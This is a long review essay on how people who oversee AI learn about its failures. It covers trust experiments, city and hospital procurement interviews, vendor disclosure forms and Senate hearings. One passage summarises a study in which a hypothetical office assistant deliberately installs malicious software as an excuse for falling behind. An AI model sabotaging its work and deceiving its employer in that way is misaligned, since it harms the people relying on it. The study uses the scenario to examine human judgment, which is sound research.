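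More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the tool had failed on easy diagrams and 25 when it had failed on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more, so the difficulty of the diagrams may have affected beliefs without affecting bids.

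The participants had also seen ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to generalize from a single mistake. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people who made 60 decisions about ChatGPT also had many results. Still, an overseer who hears about one ridiculous answer would benefit from asking for the error rate before drawing conclusions.

People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did react to easy failures. Among participants who had seen five such failures, this group bid 9 cents less than those who read or watched something about AI at least weekly. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the overseers who follow AI least would be the ones most easily put off by easy failures.

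### Learning too little and assuming too much

Bids for the diagram tool were only 6 cents lower after five failures in ten than after one. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate she had just seen, and who didn't mind risk, would have lowered her bid by 20 cents, from about 45 cents to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool. But slow learning also appears in an experiment that measured beliefs directly.

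Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with one simulated assistant on three kinds of task. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants either answered on their own or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and said how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

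The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In this setting, the rule comes to

$$\text{change in belief} = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

where $f$ is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, $m$ is the belief beforehand, and $t$ is the number of the round. The remaining term, $n_0$, measures how firmly a person held her first belief, as if she had already watched that many rounds. Suppose she begins by expecting 80% accuracy and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen nine rounds. One wrong answer should lower it by $0.8/10$, or 8 points, to 72%.

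Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave her at 76%. The researchers had estimated $n_0$ by asking people in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so people changed their minds less than their own predictions implied.

Participants also carried beliefs over to tasks where they didn't apply. For every 10 points higher a participant's final accuracy estimate was on one task, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh on each task as the rational standard, which seems too strict. If you know nothing else about a system, its bad grammar is a mild reason to doubt its travel plans. But in this experiment, accuracy on one task was a misleading guide to accuracy on the next, because the researchers had set each separately.

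People therefore learned too little about the current task and let their opinion of it influence their expectations of the next one too much. Overseers rarely get ten rounds in which they see the correct answer immediately, so the half-speed figure may not apply to them. Carry-over requires only an opinion formed on another task, which overseers usually have. For example, a hospital board that was pleased with a company's letter-writing software could easily be too optimistic about the same company's software for reading scans.

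### From one system to all the others

A failure at one agency can also change what people expect of a different agency's system. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, that compared people who read about an algorithm's mistakes with people who read about a human's. One study used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas whose weekly home care fell from 56 hours to 32 after the state began using an algorithm. Half of that study's 205 participants read a version in which a person had made the decision.

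Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The difference was almost the same (0.34) in a study of 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. In another study, the difference did not depend on people's scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge. Technical advisers may therefore be no less likely than non-experts to let one system's failure affect their judgment of the next system they consider buying.

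Longoni and colleagues argue that people generalise because algorithms all seem alike to them. In a study of 403 people, some read that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. This group gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.6, compared with 5.3 among people who hadn't read this, and no longer rated it significantly higher than a person. The message nearly told people what to conclude, but the result does suggest that people generalise less when they know who built each system.

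People should sometimes generalise from one AI system's failure to another system. If Arkansas and Kentucky bought the same product, or products built on the same model, a failure in Arkansas is good evidence about Kentucky's system. Longoni's participants couldn't find out whether the systems were related, but an overseer can ask her vendor. She should worry more if the failed system shares a model, a supplier or training data with hers than if it shares only the label "AI".

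Human oversight also removed the effect. In a study of 304 people, some read that the second algorithm would only make a first calculation and that a person would make the final decision. They rated a mistake as no more likely than people did when a human did all the work (4.3 against 4.6). But the scenario didn't indicate that this person would have the time or skill to catch an error. The letter-writers studied by Rismani and colleagues also had the final decision, and they accepted suggestions that contained mistakes. An overseer who stops worrying when she hears that "a human makes the final decision" may go from overestimating the risk of a mistake to underestimating it.

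These beliefs could discourage people from applying for public benefits. Among 201 people who were expecting a child or had one under 18, those who read about an algorithm's mistakes said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits in their own state than those who read about a person's mistakes (a difference of 0.55 standard deviations). A city whose chatbot works well could lose applicants because another city's chatbot failed.

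In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied immoral behaviour rather than calculation errors. Some participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, while others read about one that installed ordinary software. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to do various immoral things.

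In the first experiment, with 720 people, a bad chatbot assistant raised the average for chatbot assistants from 2.7 to 3.9, and a bad human assistant raised the average for human assistants from 2.7 to 3.5. The two increases did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. One bad AI raised the average for AIs from 2.5 to 3.6, while one bad human left the average for humans almost unchanged at about 4.1.

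Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it can be read more simply as a difference in experience. People have met thousands of humans and know that they vary, so a story about one more bad colleague adds little. Most participants had much less experience of AI, so a single story could change their views more. Even after reading about Ezal the AI, participants rated AIs as less likely to behave immorally than other participants rated humans.

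The first experiment also fits poorly with Longoni and colleagues' results, because it compared equally narrow groups and found no significant difference between AI and humans. Perhaps people generalise more from incompetence than from malice, or perhaps office assistants of any kind seem alike. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and others in which people who had used several algorithms became less willing to use the rest after one performed badly. Spillover between AI systems is therefore fairly well supported, but it is less certain that this spillover is always stronger than spillover between people.

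These findings plausibly apply to overseers, because most participants formed their opinions from someone else's account, as overseers do. It is harder to say what an official will believe a month later, when she receives the contract, because participants gave their ratings within minutes of reading. Manoli and colleagues list persistence over weeks or months as a question for future research.

### Seeing the mistake for yourself

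People who watch an algorithm make mistakes may abandon it even when it is the best option available. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether to base their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

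According to Longoni and colleagues' summary of this research, people had no strong preference between an algorithm and a human adviser before they knew how either performed. After seeing both give bad advice, they turned away from the algorithm more than from the human. But other researchers have found that people trust algorithms over humans or fail to notice algorithms' errors. Recent results with generative AI also look less dramatic. Bids for the diagram tool fell gradually, and even people who had watched it fail half the time still paid to use it. That experiment had no human alternative, so it can't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person.

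An overseer who decides whether software or staff will do a job faces a choice somewhat like the one Dietvorst's participants faced, but she is less likely to have watched either one work. If she has only a list of the software's errors, she should ask for a similar list for the staff it would replace, though perhaps nobody recorded their mistakes.

Longoni and colleagues also cite research by Berger and others in which people lost no more confidence in an algorithm that could learn than in a human. The city manager, who wrongly believes that her chatbot learns from its conversations, might therefore forgive an error that it will keep making.

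Explaining why an AI system might err can increase people's trust in it after they see it fail. In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated detector. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable detector. When the researchers explained why the detector might err, students trusted it and relied on it more, even when their trust was unwarranted.

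The result is old and the detector was simple, but vendors' incident reports present a similar situation. Suppose the benefits chatbot quotes the wrong income limit, and the vendor explains that the chatbot retrieved an outdated document. Even if the explanation is true, the city manager still doesn't know how many other documents are out of date. She has reason to be more confident in the chatbot only if the vendor has changed something and tested the change.

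### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn a system's error boundary. Participants worked with a simulated AI adviser and had to find out for themselves when to overrule it. They did better when the adviser's errors followed a simple rule and when it failed every time the rule applied. An adviser that fails on every form from before 2010 is much easier to work around than one that fails on a third of those forms, and only if they are also handwritten, even if the second adviser makes fewer mistakes overall.

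Anthis and colleagues make a related suggestion to explain why easy failures didn't put people off. They point out that we rely on calculators without hesitation, even though calculators are nothing like people, because we know what they can and can't do. In their experiment, the AI failed only on the simplest diagrams or only on the most complex, so either pattern was fairly easy to see. They expect failures with no visible pattern to put people off more, and propose to test this. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) also notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of error.

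An overseer who doesn't use the system can ask users what they have learned about its errors. If caseworkers know the chatbot makes mistakes about residents with two jobs, the city can put that in the contract or send those residents to a person. If experienced users say they still can't tell when it will be wrong, a high accuracy figure should reassure the overseer less.

Updates can make what users have learned out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal's group had people decide whether products were defective, with advice from an AI that changed partway through. When the new version was more accurate overall but made errors in cases where people had learned to trust the old one, the people and the AI together could do worse than before. The researchers therefore proposed a measure of how compatible an update is with users' experience:

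$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose a hospital's old software reads 900 of 1,000 test scans correctly, and the new version reads 930 correctly. The vendor will report an improvement of three percentage points. But if the new version misreads 40 of the original 900, its compatibility with the old version is $860/900$, or about 96%, and doctors have good reason to trust the software on those 40 scans when they shouldn't. The new version also correctly reads 70 scans that the old one got wrong, so the hospital may well want the update. The board could approve it on the condition that the vendor tells doctors what kinds of scan the 40 are.

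The loss in the experiment depended on participants having learned, through direct use, where the old version was reliable. A board member who never learned this does not have to unlearn it, but her approval still rests on the old version's results.

### Warnings that fade

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while an overseer may be responsible for a system for years. The best evidence on longer periods comes from studies of drivers. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, but its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In a 2013 study by Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, 51 people used such a system in a driving simulator three times over six weeks.

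Beggiato and Krems had three groups of drivers use the same system after reading different descriptions of it. One group read a correct description of its limits, another read an idealised one that left out the problems, and the third read about problems that never occurred. With experience, the other two groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group, and problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their models.

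For the third group, forgetting was the right response, because the warnings were false. But drivers could also forget a true warning about a rare problem, since a driver who hasn't met a problem can't tell whether it is rare or imaginary. In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 people drove a real car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Limits that these drivers didn't experience also tended to disappear from their mental models.

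The simulator study also found that accurate warnings did little harm to trust. Trust grew steadily among drivers who knew the system's real limits from the start, and it also grew, from a lower level, among those given false warnings. It fell and did not recover among drivers who had read the idealised description. A vendor who hides a system's weaknesses may therefore lose more trust than one who lists them, if the customer eventually encounters those weaknesses.

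Overseers often won't. Suppose the benefits chatbot makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 500, and the city manager tries it 100 times in her first year. The chance that she never sees the mistake is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{100} \approx 82\%$$

If the chatbot has 50,000 conversations with residents that year, it will make the mistake about 100 times. Nothing in her own experience would remind her of the warning she read before signing. If she forgets it, as the drivers did, she may see no reason to keep paying someone to read a sample of conversations.

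Drivers could correct their beliefs through experience on the road, but an overseer has only the information that reaches her. A short quarterly report with a few real failures from the chatbot's logs might help her remember the warning, although the drivers' study didn't test reminders and findings about cruise control may not apply to city government. The report would need to include dull mistakes as well as ridiculous ones, and state how many conversations someone checked to find them.

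## Studies of officials who buy AI systems

The participants in those experiments were mostly members of the public, and probably few had ever bought software for an organisation. Research on people who buy AI is largely interviews about how purchasing works. Buyers reveal their beliefs about failure incidentally, when they describe what they checked, what the vendor told them and what they later regretted.

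The most detailed study of city governments is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, by Nari Johnson and colleagues. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most of the interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments, and the group included procurement specialists and chief technology officers. They knew more about software than most overseers do, though not necessarily more about machine learning. In some of the cities the council has to approve every contract, but the researchers interviewed no council members. They recruited through personal contacts, and their sample leans towards large cities. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel they had fallen behind on AI.

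### Reviews designed for ordinary software

Cities buy AI through the same procedures they use for pencils and school buses. In a full competition, the city publishes its requirements, vendors submit proposals and a panel scores them. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past technology purchase in which ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The panel then chose three finalists to give live demonstrations.

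In many of the cities, the only other check on an AI system was the IT department's standard software review. Reviewers checked whether the product was secure, easy to use, easy to set up and compatible with the city's existing systems. Johnson and colleagues point out that reviewers often assumed the software was "programmed correctly" for its purpose. They didn't typically ask whether it worked at all, whether the city's data would differ from the training data, or whether the system was valid, meaning that it measured what its buyers thought it measured. Software that predicts which families will be reported to a child-protection hotline, for instance, may be poor at predicting which children are in danger.

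This is the best evidence so far that overseers apply a mental model of ordinary software to learned systems. But it comes from a procedure, and the people following it may not think that way themselves. An employee could worry about unfamiliar data and have no place on the scorecard to say so.

The cities' spending rules also reflect an assumption about what can go wrong. In some cities, employees can buy software below a certain price with a city payment card and tell nobody. Olivia, a procurement director (the names are pseudonyms), explained that such thresholds use cost to judge a purchase's risk. That makes sense if the main danger is wasting public money, but much less for AI, because a free tool can still expose residents' private information. Adrian, an IT director, recalled an employee who had used a free transcription tool without a proper arrangement for consent to data collection.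 Cheap purchases are also hard to track. One interviewee believed that their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said that it had.

Existing policies seem to affect which failures officials think of. Kai, a privacy specialist, said her organisation's focus on privacy led her to ask vendors how they had assembled their training data and whether people had consented. Employees of cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke considerably more positively about AI for policing. With only seven cities, it is hard to tell whether the policies made people more cautious or were written by people who were already cautious.

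Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall. After harms came to light, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed at most five support calls. Experience with a system could have taught these officials what to ask for, but they gained it only after negotiating the contract.

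### Vendors as a source of beliefs

Officials had no system to try, so they learned about AI largely from the people selling it. Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives considerably influenced how cities understood the benefits and harms of their products, especially through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. An official at such a demonstration may watch a system answer a dozen questions correctly without learning anything about the ones it gets wrong.

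One team buying a chatbot didn't consider that it might give people false information. A participant said the risks of inaccuracy were "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Hallucination was already the best-known failure of chatbots, so someone on the team had quite possibly heard of it. It isn't clear from the interviews whether the team didn't know about hallucination or knew but didn't think of it at the time, like the people who remembered ways to reduce radon only when they saw photographs.

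Officials who did ask about performance could still be stuck. Jennifer, who manages a privacy programme, said her department asks vendors for figures such as R-squared, but added, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" R-squared measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the outcome}}$$

Suppose a city wants software to predict how many days a road repair will take, and the typical error is three days, which gives an average squared error of 9. If repair times in the vendor's test city had a standard deviation of six days, R-squared would be $1 - 9/36 = 0.75$. If they had a standard deviation of four days, it would be $1 - 9/16 \approx 0.44$, even though the errors would be the same size. Nobody could have told Jennifer whether 0.75 was good without knowing more about the test and how large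 an error the city could tolerate. More technical training would have helped her see what else to ask for.

Vendors often refused to answer when officials asked for accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or asked whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data. They frequently cited intellectual property. Some vendors were more open. One company disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, which gave officials a better idea of how the drones fail, and the officials changed their plans to avoid flying them where they were inaccurate.

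Vendors often provided no performance evaluations after a system was in use, either. Hana, an IT analyst, and her colleagues had to develop their own measures to find out whether their city's gunshot detector was still effective. Seven of the interviewees thought that the vendor should do this kind of monitoring. Vendors arguably should pay for it, but an official who assumes that the vendor is already doing it may be relying on checks that don't exist.

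### The FactSheet

The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, tried to help officials who don't know what to ask. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on subjects such as training data, testing and performance. More than 300 public organisations have used it.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined the information officials get from vendors. They interviewed 19 people, nine on the vendors' side and ten from public agencies, and read 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information), following a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit.

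Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. 22 forms got the lowest score on training data. No form got the top score for performance, and 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a figure.

The vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes responsible AI, so other companies might well disclose less. These vendors had different reasons for saying little. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated them as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Others worried that competitors would read their answers, since public-records laws could force a city to release them. Some lacked the information because they had built their products on another company's model and had never seen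 its training data.

Not all officials wanted technical detail. A finance specialist said they didn't care how a program worked, only how it solved the problem. That is a sensible priority, but a city needs performance results to tell whether the problem has been solved, and more than half of the forms had none.

### Why a form can't supply the missing beliefs

The table shows some of the answers that Kuehnert and colleagues quote, with questions that each one leaves open.

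| What the vendor wrote | What an official still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Training data "collected with proprietary methods" | Which places and people the data cover |
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | What the test questions were and who judged the answers |
| Precision of 79.5%, with a target of 90% | Which questions it gets wrong and whether those matter most |
| "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | Whether the faster reports contain more mistakes |

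To correct a mistaken belief, an official needs information that conflicts with it. The city manager with the benefits chatbot expects it to admit when it doesn't know an answer. If the vendor leaves the question about performance blank, she has no reason to change her mind. If the vendor writes that the chatbot has "high accuracy", she may become more confident that it will admit when it doesn't know, even though the vendor's answer didn't address that.

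Even a figure can mislead her. Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of simple questions correctly, such as when an office opens, and 70% of questions about eligibility. If 80% of the vendor's test questions were simple, its overall accuracy would be

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$$

But if only 20% of residents' questions are simple, its accuracy in the city will be

$$0.2 \times 95\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 75\%$$

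The vendor's figure is true, but the city manager would still expect 10 wrong answers in every 100 when she should expect 25. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to find out what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. An official can't tell from an answer like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" what the company tested, and so can't judge whether the test matches the claim.

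The form's questions may help by themselves, since an official who has never thought about training data might start to wonder about it when she is asked to review a vendor's answer on it. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation, following up on vague answers, and adding independent audits or trials. When one vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", an official could have described her own use and asked again. But she would first have to notice that the answer was incomplete, and the officials who most need the form are the least likely to do so.

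It is unknown how often officials notice gaps in the forms. The researchers used their own expertise to score the forms because they doubted that all officials had the knowledge to do so. Their scores measure how much information the forms contain, but some officials may sensibly read a blank space as a warning.

### Three causes of a poor decision

A city can buy a bad system because its officials don't know what to ask, because the vendor withholds information, or because the officials lack the power to refuse, and the contract may look the same in each case.

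A chatbot contract may lack an accuracy requirement for several reasons. The officials may never have considered wrong answers, like the team whose vendor didn't mention them. They may have asked for test results and been told that these were trade secrets. Or they may have judged the vendor's answers inadequate and been overruled, as happened to AI reviewers in some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied. Rebecca, a chief data officer, had more authority because her city council had made AI reviews mandatory. She rejected a purchase when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary.

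An official can have a blind spot only if they don't know what to ask and are unaware of that. One procurement specialist told the interviewers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," so she was aware of her gap. Jennifer also knew that she couldn't interpret the vendors' figures. The chatbot team more likely had a blind spot, since nobody seems to have realised that a question was missing.

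These causes need different remedies. A briefing on how chatbots fail might have helped the team that never discussed inaccuracy. It would not help a reviewer whose superiors can ignore her, or an official whose vendor refuses to release test results. That official needs a disclosure rule or an independent test. The causes can also reinforce one another. Officials who can't reject a product have little reason to learn how to judge it, and vendors rarely provided basic information that nobody had requested.

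Past contracts are a less reliable guide to what overseers believe because an official may have asked for a missing condition and failed to get it. Vendors also sometimes add AI to software that the city already uses, without any negotiation. Several employees struggled to switch such features off.

Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Kuehnert and colleagues elicited or scored anyone's mental model. They asked officials to describe a typical purchase or go through the FactSheet, and then to talk about difficulties and needs. They didn't ask each person how a particular system could fail, and they had no expert diagram to compare the answers with. Their interviews show that some officials miss important questions, but not how many officials know, for example, that a system may do worse on unfamiliar data.

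### Federal agencies, hospitals and companies

The shortage of expertise also affects much larger buyers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that some federal officials had trouble getting access to data scientists and other specialists to evaluate contractors' proposals. According to GovWin's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, a summary written for contractors, officials said the shortage also made it harder to understand risks and decide how to measure performance. FedScoop reported that the auditors examined 44 AI contracts and agreements and found that the selected agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. An official who learned about a failure mode from experience might therefore have no regular way to warn the next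 buyer.

Hospitals have sometimes bought an algorithm before anyone outside the company had tested it, so what their approvers understand matters a good deal. The closest hospital equivalent to the city interviews is *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study of a £21 million programme in England through which regional networks of hospitals bought software to help read chest scans. The study covered ten networks and drew on 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

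Each network set up a panel to choose among four to nine bids. The panels included radiologists and technical staff, yet some members doubted their knowledge of AI and their ability to tell the bids apart. Unlike the officials reading FactSheets, they often had too much information. Vendors submitted many supporting documents, some excessively technical, and members could easily miss an important detail. Some networks therefore had each member score only the criteria in their own field. This makes the reading manageable, but it could leave nobody responsible for a failure that crosses fields, such as accurate software whose results reach doctors too late. Panel members suggested it would help to see the software working on their own hospitals' imaging systems, which is a harder test for a vendor than a prepared demonstration.

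*Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Norwegian hospital trust spent two years buying software that finds fractures in X-rays, including long discussions with each qualified vendor. Clinicians still lacked confidence in the software because they considered the vendor's clinical evidence insufficient and nobody had tried it on local patients. Before using it, the trust tested it on 1,600 of its own images at one hospital and about 300 at the others.

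The software did about as well in the first hospital's test as the vendor had said it would. But it had limits that an average would hide. For example, it had trouble with children and older adults, and it could not distinguish old fractures from new ones. The trust still had a radiologist review every image the next day. It had also bought access to a platform with several AI products, so even after signing it could replace one without starting another long purchase. The radiographers, who became the software's main users, had no say before it arrived.

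Many hospitals say they test AI before using it, but it isn't clear how much testing they mean. In a survey described by UPMC Enterprises (2026), part of a US hospital group, 92% of health systems said they evaluated outside AI products before deployment. Their methods ranged from formal test protocols to small pilots and informal checks. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports a sample of 25 executives, so 92% is 23 of them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a 2026 review, cites research that found larger gaps. In one survey, 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy. In another, 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI had assessed accuracy and 56.9% had checked for bias. These surveys count procedures, and a hospital can run a pilot without anyone deciding beforehand which failures to look for.

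Even a well-informed hospital buyer may not get the evidence she wants. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (2026) notes that the English health service's purchasing frameworks require evidence of safety and effectiveness but not full disclosure of training data or methods. Hospitals therefore depend largely on the manufacturer's evidence.

Evidence about company executives is thinner. *Unmitigated?* (2026) records which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies acknowledge in public documents. These disclosures are useful for comparing what companies are willing to admit, but they are a poor guide to what the person approving a purchase believes. A company's lawyers may list inaccurate output as a risk in its annual report even if the manager buying its next chatbot never thinks to ask about it.

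## Studies of legislators and funders

Legislators, unlike city officials buying a particular chatbot, often approve money for AI systems that nobody has chosen yet. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025) lists some of the sums in that year's One Big Beautiful Bill Act, including $450 million for AI in shipbuilding and $200 million for AI to audit the Defense Department's finances. A senator voting on the audit money can't ask how often the software misses a fraudulent payment, because there may be no software yet, so she has to rely on her beliefs about what AI in general does well and badly.

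Legislators' and executives' beliefs about how AI systems fail are hard to observe. Much of the evidence about legislators concerns what they say in public or which emails they open, and the evidence about executives comes largely from people who work for them.

### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Three were about regulation in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and the views of insiders. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of about three lines each and grouped them by theme. She also kept notes on the beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators seemed to share.

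She identifies three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building it to serve American values. She says industry witnesses put these beliefs forward and senators adopted them. Participants did discuss harms, but they tended to treat them as acceptable in exchange for future benefits. She thinks this drew attention away from harms that were already happening, such as automated scams aimed at older people.

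In her best example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that would help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do this yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer and helping to stop climate change in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses", without that caveat. If he got the idea from Altman, he left the caveat out. A weakness that a vendor discloses could be lost in the same way.

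But Blumenthal also said of these uses that "we haven't really talked about them much." That fits poorly with the claim that talk of benefits crowded out talk of harms, at least at that hearing. It is also uncertain who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from him.

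How far industry dominated the hearings depends on who counts as industry. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She classifies eight of them as technology industry alone, three as industry combined with academia or ethics research, and two as formerly industry. Industry's share is 38% if only the first group counts, 52% if the second is added, and 62% if all three are included. The highest figure groups a serving chief executive with someone who has left the industry. None of the witnesses she quotes spoke at the hearings on journalism or insiders' perspectives, where present harms seem especially likely to have come up.

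Leach is an open critic of the industry, and what she calls a misunderstanding depends on her own view of AI. She writes that AI models copy patterns without learning or knowing anything, and that the technology will never live up to companies' promises. Many researchers disputed that description when she wrote it, and it is a poor fit for current systems. She quotes Senator Dick Durbin as accepting claims about AI's potential. He had heard that AI could turn a website sketched on a napkin into working code, which chatbots now do routinely. A researcher who consulted different experts would have scored his statement as correct.

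It is also hard to know what a senator believes from what he says on camera. Praise for a technology may be a courtesy before a difficult question, or a message to voters who work in the industry. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this as a belief that AI is unstoppable, but it could equally be a political forecast. People can favour a measure they expect to fail. In the same passage, Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush without rules or enough law enforcement, which sounds more like a complaint than resignation.

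If senators do believe that nobody can control AI's development, that belief could matter as much as any mistake about how AI works. A legislator who thinks regulation is futile has little reason to learn which regulation would work, just as people who thought they could do nothing about radon had little reason to test for it. We can't tell from Leach's quotations how many senators think this. She coded the hearings alone and describes themes as frequent without counting them. Also, nobody at the hearings asked the senators to explain how an AI system might fail.

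### What gets a legislator's attention

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) measured what legislators did rather than what they said. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six messages. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. Each type of message had two versions, one emphasising economic and international competition and the other emphasising ethics. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

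The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked the links, registered for a webinar that December, or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and the researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in states with less experience of AI legislation engaged more, as did those in better-resourced legislatures.

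These percentages are relative to the control group. If 10% of control offices had engaged, a 28% increase would mean 12.8% and a 34% increase would mean 13.4%, so the great majority of offices in every group would not have engaged. The study also measured engagement by office, so the person who clicked may have been an aide.

Schiff and Schiff later wrote that stories appear to help legislators "get up to speed quickly", but they hadn't tested what anyone learned. Someone could read about Williams and conclude that facial recognition makes mistakes, that police trusted it too much, or that the state should ban it. Each conclusion could lead to a different bill. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials with emails about substance use. They also suggest that stories may attract legislators' attention, but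 they too studied attention rather than learning.

An experiment on veterans' bills came closer to measuring persuasion. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) arranged for legislators in one southern state to get the same policy information in face-to-face briefings from either an advocate for veterans or a legislative staff member. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect on whether legislators publicly sponsored the bills, but the staff member's raised sponsorship by about four percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills.

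Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates. That is plausible, but the experiment had only one advocate and one staff member, so one may have been better at briefing people. In three further experiments, lobbyists emailed legislators in a northern state about higher education and asked them to post their support online. These experiments also found no effect, but hardly any legislators posted, and in one experiment none did.

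Companies may have more influence over AI policy than these lobbyists had over veterans and universities, because legislators have fewer other people to ask about AI. Even so, the results are a reason to be careful with Leach's argument that senators absorb whatever industry tells them. The results also measure public positions, and a legislator can sponsor a bill to please a colleague while still misunderstanding the problem it addresses.

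### Accounts from people who advise lawmakers

Some people have closely observed legislators learning about AI. Their accounts are testimony, and most of these observers have a stake in the conclusion that lawmakers need more help.

Kiri Wagstaff, who worked on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and spent almost two decades there, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024. In slides for her talk *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026), she describes Congress as "hungry for technical expertise". The fellowship programme that placed her had 36 fellows for about 90 openings. This shortage of fellows is good evidence that offices want help, but not of what they get wrong.

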